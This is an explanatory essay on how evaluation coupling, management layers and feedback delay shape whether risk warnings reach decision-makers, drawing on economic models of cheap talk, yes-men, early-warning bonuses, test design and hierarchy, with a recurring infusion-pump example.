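# How organizational structure affects whether risk information reaches decision-makers

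## How risk information travels up an organization

Risk information is anything people in an organization know that bears on the chance or size of a future harm, such as a crack in a part, a borrower who has stopped answering the phone, or an AI model that behaved oddly in a test. Engineers, nurses, loan officers and inspectors tend to come across it first. The people who can halt a product or refuse a loan usually sit several levels higher, and they know little about the matter beyond what others choose to tell them.

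What people tell decision-makers about risk depends partly on character and partly on the structure of the organization. Three structural features matter especially: whether the person who receives a report also judges the reporter, how many levels of management the report must pass through, and how long bad reporting can go on before anyone sees the damage. Most of the evidence comes from banks, audit firms, hospitals, airlines and space agencies. Frontier AI companies face the same problem, but their record is much shorter.

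### One warning, four steps

A hypothetical test engineer works for a company that makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. The low-battery alarm fails to sound in three of her 400 bench tests. Only the division head can stop shipments, and a team lead, a department manager and a vice president rank between the two. The warning helps only if the engineer notices the fault and reports it, all three managers pass it on, and the division head acts.

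People can see a warning sign without recognizing it as a risk. The engineer may see three silent alarms and blame a worn cable on the test rig, in which case she doesn't think she has anything to report. Hospital data give some idea of how often this happens. For the 2025 report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reviewed 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2018. It found that 299 had been harmed in care, and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked these events up. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals replied about 266 events. Of these events, 49 percent appeared in no reporting or surveillance system, and the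 office could not tell for another 16 percent. In 46 percent of the missed cases staff had not thought of the event as harm, and in 18 percent the hospital did not make a practice of recording that kind of event. Hospitals were no more likely to catch severe harm than temporary harm. They had missed even more events in the office's 2012 review, 86 percent according to TechTarget. Fear of a superior is not among the reported reasons, though staff may well have left it out when explaining themselves to a federal inspector.

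Suppose the engineer finds a fault in a circuit she helped design. She would normally tell her team lead, who also writes her annual review and has promised to ship by June. This is evaluation coupling, in which the person who receives a report also controls the reporter's pay, promotion or job. The engineer may have what economists call career concerns, meaning that her wish to look capable to those who decide her future affects what she does. Reporting a fault in her own work will not make her look capable, so she may say nothing, or write that alarm behavior "merits monitoring". The company could decouple the two roles by having different people receive reports and evaluate the reporter, for instance by setting up a safety office that has no say over her salary. If she can go to that office without going through her managers, it is also a bypass channel, as are hotlines and outside regulators.

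A layer is a level of authority that a report must pass on its way up, and the warning in the pump company must pass three. If each manager independently passes on nine warnings in ten, more than a quarter never reach the division head. But managers also stop reports that should be stopped. For example, the department manager may know that the test rig does have a bad cable. A missed warning is a real risk that nobody passes on, and a false alarm is a reported risk that is not real. A manager who forwards everything to avoid missed warnings will overwhelm the division head with false alarms.

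A warning can also reach decision-makers but lose its meaning on the way. Research on lending distinguishes hard information, which one person can write down and a stranger can check, from soft information, which depends on the judgment of the person who gathered it and loses meaning as it passes from one person to the next. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, give the example of a lender who can produce records showing that a borrower paid bills on time, but cannot fully document that the borrower is honest. Scoring the borrower's honesty would not produce hard information unless everyone meant the same thing by a given score.

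People do convert soft information into hard information, but some of it is lost. Liberti and Petersen describe how nineteenth-century American credit bureaus collected impressions and rumors from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to two scores, one for net worth and one for the ability and willingness to repay. A merchant could then sell on credit to a stranger in a distant city without speaking to the people whose opinions the scores were based on. In the pump company, the count of three failures in 400 tests is hard information. The engineer also has a sense, after ten years with this kind of circuit, that the fault will get worse as batteries age. That is soft information, and it is more alarming than the count. A slide for the vice president that gives alarm reliability as 99.25 percent is accurate but omits the engineer's concern about aging batteries.

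Finally, the division head has to act on the warning. HHS OIG had enough information to trace how hospitals responded to 48 of the harm events they captured. According to Fierce Healthcare, the hospitals investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11. When hospitals chose not to investigate, they said that nobody could have prevented the harm, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that it was an expected complication of the treatment. Some of those judgments were presumably right, but the counts don't show which were excuses. In *Sensemaking and the distortion of critical upward communication in organizations*, Tourish and Robson describe how staff suppress criticism and managers disregard much of the muted criticism that still reaches them.

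Whether anyone learns from a failure at any of these steps depends on feedback delay, the time between a bad decision or false report and the point when people can see its consequences and trace them back to it. A trader's bad bet may show up in that evening's accounts. A pump alarm that fails intermittently may not harm a patient until years after the division head approved the shipment, and people may attribute the death to the patient's illness. If the alarm fails while a nurse happens to be in the room, the failure may be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting near misses can greatly shorten the delay.

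### McEntire's theory of dysmemic pressure

Jeremy McEntire, who runs engineering at Wander, combined coupling, layers and delay in a theoretical paper in December 2025. He calls the outcome dysmemic pressure. In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, he describes it as "a selection force", meaning that in a large organization, reports that please superiors can spread better than accurate ones.

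The sender and receiver of a report may want different things. Formal models of reporting predict that messages grow vaguer as their interests diverge, until they carry no information. McEntire adds that people pick up simple stories more readily than complicated ones, copy high-status colleagues, and go along with the majority. Once cheerful status reports are normal, an employee who files a gloomy one draws more attention to herself than to the problem, and her accurate report changes little while everyone else's stays cheerful. Nobody gains by being the first to report accurately, so the cheerful reports continue even when many people privately know they are wrong.

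From this he derives five predictions:

- The further apart the things that advance a career and the things that help the organization, the less an upward report will tell its reader. Firms that dismiss the people they do not promote should hear less truth than firms with secure jobs, and employees who could easily find work elsewhere should speak more plainly.
- Reports get worse when their recipient also evaluates the sender, and better when somebody else does the evaluating.
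- If the output of a process counts toward people's evaluations, they will in time run the process for the sake of the evaluations. Plans that determine bonuses should become poorer forecasts over the years.
- Campaigns for new values that leave pay and promotion alone will work for a while and then fade.
- An organization in which the pressure is strong can recover only through a shock from outside, such as a regulator's intervention or a collapse in its market.

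McEntire expects the pressure against honest reporting to be strongest where information passes through many people and where consequences take a long time to appear or are hard to attribute. By this reasoning, a trading desk would report more honestly than a strategic planning department.

He supports this with theory and case studies of Nokia, the space shuttle Challenger and the bank Wells Fargo, but offers no measurements. All three cases are failures, so they cannot show how many organizations with the same structure did fine. He acknowledges that his predictions give the direction of an effect but not its size, and he assesses his proposed remedies by reasoning alone.

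Employees' silence explains only part of what went wrong at Wells Fargo, because some warnings did travel up the organization. In McEntire's account, employees under heavy sales quotas opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2002 and 2016. Complaints came in through the ethics hotline and regional managers raised concerns, but the bank blamed individual employees rather than its sales targets.

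McEntire's later experiment, *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026), tested how structure affects the work of AI agents, none of which had a warning to deliver. He set up agents in four arrangements, gave each arrangement the same programming job, model and $50 budget, and scored the results out of 28. A single agent got full marks. The trade magazine GEN reports 64 percent for agents under a coordinator, 32 percent for agents that coordinated through a shared environment, and zero for a pipeline in which specialized agents worked in sequence. Because AI agents have no promotions to lose, McEntire takes the result to confirm that such failures come from structure and not from human psychology. But if the work suffers with no careers at stake, the damage must come from the handoffs, so the experiment doesn't support the prediction about bosses who judge their informants.

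### Why silence is hard to measure

Warnings that nobody sends leave no record, so they are hard to count. The number of warnings people do send is a poor substitute, because it rises both when there is more danger and when people are more willing to report it. A hospital that logs 500 incidents a year may be less safe than one that logs 50, or its staff may report a larger share of incidents.

An independent record can help show what an organization misses. HHS OIG could measure how much harm hospitals missed because its own reviewers had already found it. This method works only for harm that has already happened, since a fault that has hurt nobody doesn't appear in a patient's chart. It also doesn't quite measure whether people speak up, because the most common sources for the events hospitals captured were reviews of medical records (54 percent) and real-time monitoring of patients (40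 percent), according to Fierce Healthcare.

Researchers can also ask managers how much they think gets through. Kato, Numagami and colleagues (2013), in *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms*, surveyed middle managers in 137 business units of 21 companies. On average, the managers estimated that the head of their unit really knew about 73 percent of the operational-level bad news he or she should know. The figure is based on managers' beliefs about what their unit heads knew, and it leaves out bad news that never reached the managers themselves. Managers in the same unit also agreed too little for Kato and colleagues to treat their answers as a shared view of the facts.

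Inquiries after disasters can examine events in detail because investigators can read the memos and question everyone involved. But they cover only the cases that ended badly, and a memo that looks prophetic afterwards may have been filed among many equally serious warnings about things that never happened.

Even if silence could be measured well, the effect of structure would be hard to isolate, because organizations aren't assigned their structures at random. A nuclear plant has more layers of review and more reporting channels than a bakery because it is more dangerous, and a naive comparison would make the channels look like the source of the danger. In banking, Liberti and Petersen find that the information a lender has helps determine which structures are workable, and that the structure then limits which information the lender can use. A flat bank that handles soft information well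 may therefore be flat because it handles such information.

The Japanese survey has the same weakness. Kato and colleagues found no significant link between the number of layers and the share of bad news that reached the head of the unit, although units with more layers passed fewer strategic ideas upward. Layers may do little to block bad news, or companies with many layers may have built formal routines to compensate, which a survey taken at a single point in time would not show. Units where more bad news got through also rated themselves as more profitable than their competitors, but Kato and colleagues concede that they cannot establish causation.

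### Four views of the problem

Because there is so little direct measurement, researchers have relied on theory, and their explanations fall into four broad groups. On the incentive view, people soften or withhold reports because candor can hurt their standing with whoever decides their pay and promotion. Writers on hierarchy disagree about the layers a report passes through, with some arguing that warnings get lost at each layer and others that each layer helps catch mistakes. On the learning view, people keep reporting badly, and their superiors keep believing them, because correction is slow to come. On the culture view, reporting depends on what a workplace has come to regard as normal or as unsafe to mention, and a new reporting line may do little to change that.

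## The incentive view of distorted reports

The incentive view holds that reports go wrong even when everyone is sensible and nobody sets out to deceive. Economists have modeled what an employee will report when her superiors know that her interests differ from theirs. Most of these models are simple enough to check by hand, so it is fairly easy to see where they do and don't support decoupling.

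### How a small bias makes reports vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender's message is cheap talk, meaning the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver cannot verify it at the time. The receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from her own.

In a simplified version of the infusion-pump company, the test engineer reports directly to the division head. The alarm's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the engineer knows it. The division head chooses how freely to ship, from 0 (recall every pump) to 1 (no restrictions), and wants this choice to match the safety level. The engineer, who helped design the circuit, wants the choice to exceed the safety level by an amount b, the engineer's bias. Each person's loss is the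 square of the difference between the actual choice and the one that person wanted.

Exact reports break down even if b is only 0.05. If the division head believed every number, the engineer would report a safety level of 0.40 as 0.45 to get her own preferred decision. The division head would learn to subtract 0.05, the engineer would then add 0.10, and before long the numbers would mean nothing.

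Broad categories are more credible, because the engineer can exaggerate only by jumping to the next category, which may push the decision further than she wants. With b at 0.05, she can credibly use three messages. "Serious problem" means a safety level below about 0.13, "some concern" means 0.13 to 0.47, and "all is well" means anything above 0.47. The division head responds to each with the middle of its range: 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An engineer who sees 0.40 wants a decision of 0.45. She honestly reports "some concern" because the resulting decision, 0.30, is closer to what she wants than the 0.73 she would get by reporting "all is well."

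Each cut-off is the level of alarm at which the engineer finds the two neighboring messages equally good, so the decision she wants there must lie halfway between the decisions they produce. It follows that each category must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b at 0.05 the widths are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so "all is well" covers more than half of all states. A fourth category won't fit, because even if the lowest had almost no width, the other three would need at least 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. In general, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At b = 0.25 even two messages are impossible, so the report is always the same and carries no information.

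| Bias b | Most messages possible | Share of states that "all is well" covers | Error left, as a share of the error with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 19% |
| 0.025 | 4 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 4% |

The last column gives the division head's average squared error. Three coarse messages remove about four-fifths of this error, so vague reports can still be very useful.

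Bad news stays more precise than good news. The division head knows the engineer leans toward reassurance, and so can take her report of a serious problem almost at face value. A reassuring report could come from an engineer with an excellent alarm or from one with a mediocre alarm who has a deadline to meet. The categories at the safe end of the scale have to be wide because engineers with mediocre alarms would otherwise claim them. This is partly acceptable for risk information, since the worst states are still reported when the bias is small, but an alarm with a safety level of 0.5 gets the same report as one at 0.95.

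The division head in this model knows that "all is well" covers more than half the range, and she acts accordingly, so the report doesn't fool her. The theory can therefore explain why reports lose detail, but not why executives are so often astonished by a disaster, unless those executives underestimate how much their subordinates want to please. The engineer also loses from the vagueness. Before running the tests, she would gladly commit to reporting exact numbers if she could, because she loses more from the division head's poorly informed decisions than she gains by shading.

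The three-message outcome is only the best of several stable outcomes. Two messages would also be stable, and so would reports that carry no information, since an engineer whose reports nobody reads has no reason to write them carefully. The underlying theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its proof and supplied a correct version in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. A later paper, *Noisy talk*, shows that a clearer channel is not always better, because in the same uniform case a small amount of random error in transmission can leave people better off at almost every level of bias.

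McEntire treats evaluation coupling as a source of this bias, which would mean that decoupling works by shrinking b. In the table, cutting b from 0.05 to 0.025 adds only one message but roughly halves the remaining error. However, the engineer's bias may also have sources that would remain if her annual review moved to another office. She may be proud of the circuit, or her whole team may get a bonus if the pump ships by June.

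All this applies to soft information, which the division head can't check. Hard information needs a different theory. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. In those models, if the division head knows that the engineer ran 400 tests and the engineer doesn't mention the result, the division head should assume the worst, so the engineer may as well disclose any result but the worst. People only partly behaved this way in the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, where senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average, which suggests that withholding benefited them. Withholding should be even safer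 in most workplaces, where a superior often doesn't know that there was anything to report.

### Bosses who reward agreement

Crawford and Sobel take the sender's bias as given. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how a firm can create that bias by trying to get its employees to work hard. He studies subjective performance evaluation, in which a supervisor judges work by opinion because there is no objective measure.

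The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* describes the mechanism. A boss wants to know some quantity, such as how often an alarm fails. An employee can estimate it, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate will be. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, he can judge her work only by how close her estimate comes to his.

Suppose the team lead privately thinks the alarm fails twice in a thousand tests, while the engineer's work points to eight. If she has no idea what he thinks, her best guess at his figure is her own honest estimate, and paying her for agreement leads her to work carefully. Once she learns that he thinks two, she does better to report four or five. Her report then mixes his opinion with her evidence, and he may not be able to separate them. She also has a reason to spend time finding out what he thinks instead of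 testing.

Strong rewards therefore get people to work but also to conform, so the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that workers' urge to conform is likely to push firms toward more centralized decisions.

There are two good objections to this. An Overcoming Bias post points out that a boss in Prendergast's position ought to hide his opinion until the report is in, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually announce theirs. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who take disagreement among a middle manager's subordinates as a sign that he is a fool. A middle manager would then want visible agreement more than accurate estimates. The second objection is that reports can also be biased toward disagreement. One reader of the post replied that disagreeing with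 management was more fashionable at the places they had worked, partly because engineers like to look smarter than the people in suits.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, object to the theory itself. They show that under what they call integrity contracts, the worker both exerts effort and reports truthfully, so judging people subjectively doesn't have to produce conformity. It may still often do so, since few supervisors write such contracts.

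An employee may have reason to hide bad news even if she and her boss both want the project to succeed. In Yufeng Sun's *Ignorance is bliss* (2019), a principal picks a project and hires an agent to try it out. When the agent reports trouble, the principal has to decide whether the project or the agent is bad.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The division head is 90 percent sure that the new alarm design is sound and 70 percent sure that the engineer is competent. A competent engineer always gets the right answer, and an incompetent one is no more accurate than a coin toss. The engineer reports that the design is unsound. By Bayes' rule, the division head should now be only 32 percent sure that the engineer is competent, but still 61 percent sure that the design is sound. The reasonable response is to replace the engineer and keep the design. A favorable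 report would have raised the division head's confidence in the engineer's competence to 81 percent. Any engineer who can foresee this, or has seen it happen to a colleague, will hesitate to report a fault.

If the division head had started with no opinion about the design, the same bad report would have left the engineer's standing at 70 percent. Yufeng Sun concludes that a principal may do better to avoid learning much about a project in advance. The principal will choose worse projects at the start but hear sooner when one is failing. This result holds only when the information available to her beforehand is limited.

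Employees with good reputations may be the most likely to hide bad news. In Yiman Sun's *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (2019), an agent can pay to conceal bad news from an evaluator, and does so only if it secures a significantly longer tenure. When a single piece of bad news would be conclusive, the agent always conceals it if her reputation is above a threshold, and conceals it only sometimes or never if her reputation is below it. The possibility of concealment also hurts good agents, presumably because a clean record is then weaker evidence that they are good.

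These models support handing the evaluation to someone who has no stake in the project and no opinion about it. But without an opinion about the project, the evaluator has nothing to judge the engineer's reports against. In the example, a neutral evaluator remains 70 percent sure of the engineer's competence whatever she reports, so an incompetent engineer is as safe as a competent one. A personnel office that can't tell careful testing from careless testing will need another basis for its evaluation. It may count reports or ask the team lead for his view, and asking him brings the coupling back.

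### Paying for early warnings

A company could reward people for reporting bad news. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out what this would cost the company. In their model, a manager runs a project and can either work hard or coast, and the company cannot see which. During the project, he privately learns how likely it is to succeed and reports this to the company, which may then cancel it.

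In an invented example, a project earns $60,000 if it succeeds and loses $60,000 if it fails. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of $1,000. If he doesn't work hard, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Working hard is like drawing two such chances and keeping the higher one, which raises the average chance from 50 to 67 percent.

If the company never cancels, a $6,000 bonus for success is just enough to make him work, because hard work raises his chance of earning it by one-sixth. He also has no reason to hide bad news, since his bonus depends only on how the project turns out. The company can use his warning to prepare for failure, for instance by licensing a rival technology. Levitt and Snyder find that the company pays nothing extra for warnings as long as its response doesn't affect the project's outcome.

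Now suppose the company cancels every project with less than an even chance of success. A manager who gives a warning loses his chance at the success bonus, so the company has to pay him for the warning. But it can't tell whether a canceled project was unlucky or neglected. Managers who neglect their projects will collect the warning payment half the time, while those who work hard will collect it only a quarter of the time. To keep the manager both honest and hard-working, the company has to pay $12,000 for success and $6,000 for a warning that leads to cancellation. Its average bonus bill rises from $4,000 to $8,500.

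Levitt and Snyder prove that this ranking holds generally. The manager should earn most for success, less for an honest warning, and least for a failure he didn't predict. They also show that the company gains by promising to let some losing projects run. With these numbers, it should cancel a project only when the chance of success is below about 36 percent, even though projects below 50 percent lose money on average. This policy earns the company about $18,200 per project after bonuses, compared with $16,500 if it cancels every losing project and $16,000 if it never cancels.

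Such a promise is hard to keep, because a company that has just heard bad news will want to cancel. A company that can't commit itself may do better not to ask for warnings. It can get around this by paying the same bonuses and letting the manager decide whether to cancel, which works even if his information is too soft to write into a contract. Levitt and Snyder also mention executives who are too busy to interfere and "skunk works", teams that a company moves off site with their own budget.

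The calculation concerns profit. Letting a doubtful product run to preserve somebody's motivation is much harder to defend if its failures injure patients, particularly when the company doesn't bear the full cost of the injuries. For safety work, the better lesson is probably that warnings will be expensive to get, and that a company offering large bonuses for success and nothing for warnings should expect few warnings.

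The model implies that an organization can achieve decoupling by getting warnings from people who aren't responsible for the project. Levitt and Snyder think independent auditors and outside consultants are useful because they don't have to prove they worked hard on the project and so have no reason to hide its problems. But outsiders seldom know as much as the manager, and they can lose their independence. A consultant who has helped to change an organization has a record of his own to defend, and some managers hire consultants to support a position they already hold. Levitt and Snyder offer all of this as anecdote because they had no systematic data to test the model.

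### Tests that are built to pass

So far, the employee has received her information more or less automatically. In practice, whoever decides which tests to run may prefer not to find out too much. In Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, a sender who must spend resources to acquire information passes on everything she learns but chooses to learn less. Her reports are honest, so an investigation looking for suppressed findings would find none.

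*Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) studies a manager who wants his superiors to adopt a product he developed, whether or not it is good. He designs the test, sees the result, and can falsify his report, though doing so does him some harm. A superior can audit the report, but an audit reveals only what the test found.

Suppose the company considers 300 new alarm designs, of which 180 are safe. The division head therefore starts out 60 percent sure that any one of them is safe, and she will ship only if she is at least 90 percent sure. If her audits always work, the manager will gain nothing by lying, so he reports results accurately but designs a lenient test. It passes all 180 safe designs and 20 of the 120 unsafe ones. Exactly 90 percent of the 200 that pass are safe, which is just enough to persuade her to ship. But shipping and not shipping are then equally good for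 her, so she is no better off than she would be without the test.

If audits sometimes fail, the manager will be tempted to report some failed tests as passes. The division head knows this and rejects some of the passes she can't confirm, so he has to offer a stricter test to persuade her. At the extreme, the test catches all 120 unsafe alarms and he falsifies the results for 20 of them. If the audit fails, she is in the same position as before, with 200 reported passes of which 180 are safe, but if it works, she can catch unsafe alarms that the lenient test would have passed without any falsification. Alonso and Câmara conclude that encouraging informative tests and discouraging misreporting often conflict, and that a company can do best with a fully informative test and some falsified reports.

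This result depends on several assumptions. The division head has to commit in advance to imperfect audits, even though she would want a perfect audit once the test design was settled. She also has to see how the manager designed the test. If an outside body such as a regulator sets the test, the conflict disappears and she should audit as thoroughly as she can. This is a strong argument for setting safety-test protocols before the product team has any say in them.

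Alonso and Câmara also find that the company gains by having one person design the test and another run it and report the result, even if both want the product approved. A manager who does both jobs bears the burden of falsifying bad results, so he prefers a lenient test that produces fewer of them. A separate designer doesn't bear that burden and is willing to choose a stricter test. An unbiased designer would be better still, since the company could then have a fully informative test and perfect audits, but unbiased people who know enough are hard to find. Alonso and Câmara cite reports by the consulting firm McKinsey that analysts who work in isolation from the business often lack the knowledge to design useful tests. Firms therefore bring in people from the business units, whose careers depend on how those units do.

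### When the new evaluator has a bias too

Decoupling can also replace one bias with another. Suppose the pump company moves the engineer's review to a safety office that gives her credit for finding hazards. She now wants the division head to think the alarm is a little less safe than it is. If the new bias is as large as the old one, the Crawford and Sobel example is reversed. The cut-offs move to 0.53 and 0.87, and the report that means "dangerous" covers more than half of all states. The division head can rely on reassurance, because the engineer has no reason to offer it falsely, but can't tell a catastrophic fault from a moderate one. That may be worse than before if the division head has to decide which product to recall first.

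Even a small difference in interests can slant advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who ranks projects just as his principal does but ignores what she would gain by rejecting them all. He still recommends projects that look good over ones he knows are better, because he fears she will otherwise choose none. A safety officer who shares the company's goals might similarly propose the fix management is likely to accept instead of the one that would work best.

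An office that receives honest reports may still distort them when it passes them on. *Organizational Structures and Manipulable Aggregate Information* (Celik, Shin and Strausz, 2017) models a top management that hears privately from each subunit about its costs and then announces only the total. The contracts that get the subunits to tell the truth can give management a reason to misstate that total. The model is about production costs, but a safety office that condenses forty confidential warnings into one rating has the same opportunity to misstate the result.

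A company can sometimes change what the reporter stands to lose without changing the evaluator. Levitt and Snyder observe that nobody needs to worry whether a pilot will report a fault in the aircraft, because the pilot is on board. They suggest that an airline that doubted its mechanics could send them on the flight.

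## Two views of hierarchy, as filter and as check

Crawford and Sobel's model has one sender and one receiver, but in the infusion-pump company, three managers stand between the engineer and the division head, and each decides what to pass on. Some theorists expect these managers to lose or soften her warning. Others expect them to catch her mistakes and to pass on more than they would if their own decisions were final.

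### How layers lose warnings

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumes that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. His theory covers people whose work has no market price and whose promotion therefore depends on their superiors' opinion of them. This includes some employees of profit-making companies, and would include most safety testers.

Downs expects such officials to distort what they tell their superiors, and he argues that the distortions often accumulate as the number of levels rises. When every manager wants to please the one above, the errors run in the same direction, and the people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The errors might cancel out if one manager exaggerated a risk and the next played it down. Officials distort orders in the same way as they pass them down, so a division head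 who asks for more testing may not get it.

The economist Gordon Tullock, quoted by Econlib, compared bureaucracy to the children's game of whispering down the lane, in which a message gets more garbled with each whisper. In theory, as Mises Wire describes it, each manager selects the most important information from his subordinates' reports and sends it up. Tullock thought an ambitious manager would instead send up whatever pleased his superior.

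Superiors can also reduce how much their subordinates find out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The division head has formal authority over shipments. If she knows nothing about alarms, she will usually do what the engineer recommends, and the engineer has real authority. If she investigates for herself, she may overrule the engineer, and the risk of wasted work gives the engineer less reason to investigate.

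In an invented example, an engineer works in proportion to the chance that her findings will count. When her division head finds the answer 20 percent of the time, the engineer finds it 80 percent of the time. If the division head raises her rate to 60 percent, the engineer's falls to 40 percent, and the chance that at least one of them knows the answer drops from 84 to 76 percent.

The engineer may also withhold what she knows, because the division head could use it to overrule her. Aghion and Tirole find that when a superior and a subordinate have very different interests, the subordinate shares more if she holds the power to decide. But their argument applies to open-ended questions. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer scrutiny makes people behave better. A manager who checks that the engineer ran 400 tests probably does less harm than one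 who habitually replaces her conclusions with his own.

Stein (2000) argues in *Information Production and Capital Allocation* that the discouragement depends on whether the information is soft or hard. He describes a loan officer in Little Rock who works hard to learn about local businesses but cannot prove what he knows. When headquarters moves the money to Tulsa, his effort is wasted, and he has less reason to make it again. Stein later wrote of "cost-of-a-boss effects", where removing the middle managers from a three-level firm can make people at the top and bottom work harder. The loan officers face less interference, and the chief executive no longer expects her immediate subordinates' research to make her own less valuable.

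Hard information reverses the result, because a manager who can prove that his projects are good will get more money for them, and so he does more research in a hierarchy than he would on his own. This does less for risk information, because managers in Stein's model say nothing when both their projects are bad, and the chief executive can't tell this from having found nothing they could prove. If managers have provable findings half the time, silence raises her estimate that both projects are bad from 25 percent to only 40 percent. Managers also put too much work into documentation, and the firm gets well-documented reports that contain little of use.

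Psychologists have suggested two further reasons why employees may stay silent even when everyone wants the organization to succeed. In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) describe them as evaluation apprehension (fear of being assessed) and lack of control (the sense that one's efforts don't affect the outcome). They cite experiments in which people exposed to noise they could not control tolerated frustration less and did worse at tasks. Employees who feel powerless in their daily work may stop passing any information upward, even about unrelated matters.

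More layers of management make both problems worse. Each manager faces the same discomfort and passes on less information, which gives the people below less reason to report. Decoupling might help an engineer who fears her team lead's judgment, but it would do little for one who expects a manager two levels up not to pass on her report.

### How reviewers catch mistakes

The case for hierarchy starts from the fact that managers sometimes misjudge projects, even in good faith. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing such managers. In a polyarchy, managers decide independently, and a project goes ahead if any of them approves it. In a hierarchy, every manager in a sequence must approve it. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

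The effect of hierarchy on safety depends on what needs approval. Suppose four managers each judge correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If all four must approve a shipment, the company is very cautious. It ships only 0.16 percent of unsafe pumps (0.2⁴), but also only about 41 percent of safe ones (0.8⁴). If all four must instead approve a warning before it reaches the division head, 0.16 percent of false warnings and about 41 percent of real ones get through, so the division head never receives most real warnings.

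Those percentages have different implications when false alarms greatly outnumber real warnings. In the table, employees file a hypothetical 10,000 reports, of which 100 concern real risks.

| Arrangement | Real warnings that arrive | False alarms that arrive | Readings by managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
| One layer | 80 | 1,980 | 10,000 |
| Two layers | 64 | 396 | 12,060 |
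| Four layers | 41 | 16 | 12,650 |
| Two separate routes of four layers each | 65 | 32 | 25,300 |
| Four layers with more lenient managers | 81 | 619 | 18,900 |
| Committee of four, three votes needed | 82 | 269 | 40,000 |

With no layers, the division head gets all 100 real warnings but has to find them among 9,900 false ones. With four layers, she gets only 57 reports, most of them real. A company that can investigate only 60 reports a year may reasonably prefer the four layers, though it probably shouldn't if one missed warning could kill hundreds of people.

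The fixed 80 percent, however, ignores how managers respond to having their decisions reviewed. Sah and Stiglitz argue that a middle manager who knows that others will recheck his judgment should pass more upward, and more still as the number of superiors grows. He can forward a doubtful report because someone else is likely to stop it if it is wrong. In the row with lenient managers, each passes 95 percent of real warnings and half of the false ones. Together they deliver about as many real warnings as a single strict manager, but less than a third as many false alarms.

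This is the strongest argument for layers, but it assumes that managers care only about the organization's results and the effort of screening. Reitzig and Maciejovsky point out that nobody in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy has to be anyone else's superior, so the model would also fit a sequence of equals checking one another's work. A middle manager whose superior also decides his bonus may become stricter with each added layer, because every doubtful report he forwards could count against him. Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested the opposing predictions on innovation proposals and treat each as plausible under some conditions.

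### A second route

Downs argues that duplicate and bypass channels look wasteful but are necessary, because top officials need a way to check how much the official channel distorts information. The table gives a rough idea of how much a second route could help. If each route delivers 41 percent of real warnings, both fail about 35 percent of the time, so 65 percent arrive by at least one. The share of false alarms that arrive doubles from 0.16 to 0.32 percent, adding 16 false alarms. Cutting a single route from four layers to two would deliver nearly as many real warnings but add 380 false alarms.

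The second route doubles the managers' reading. Sah (1991) draws an analogy with an engineering theorem that infinitely many unreliable components can make up a completely reliable system. To an economist, infinitely many components means an infinite cost. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, work out how large each kind of organization should be when evaluation is costly, and how much agreement a committee should require. In the table, a committee that needs three votes out of four makes fewer errors of both kinds than one manager, but all four members have to read every report.

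These gains depend on people making unrelated mistakes, which they often don't. If all four managers in a chain think silent alarms are cable faults, they will stop the same warnings, and four layers will have the same effect, good or bad, as one. A second route staffed by people who share that belief adds nothing either. Even with unrelated errors, the number of real warnings that arrive falls from 65 to 61 if both routes end with the same vice president. The errors of Downs's officials would be far from independent, since all of them lean toward what those at the top want to hear.

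### Scarce attention at the top

Layers may also help because the person at the top has little time. Perry (2026), in *Horizontal or Vertical?*, models a decision-maker who has to estimate something from two workers' imperfect readings of the situation. The decision-maker understands a worker's reading better the longer they meet and the more clearly the worker explains it. All three want the same outcome, so nobody has a reason to mislead. In the horizontal structure, the decision-maker meets each worker separately. In the vertical structure, the workers meet first, and one of them brings the decision-maker a combined estimate.

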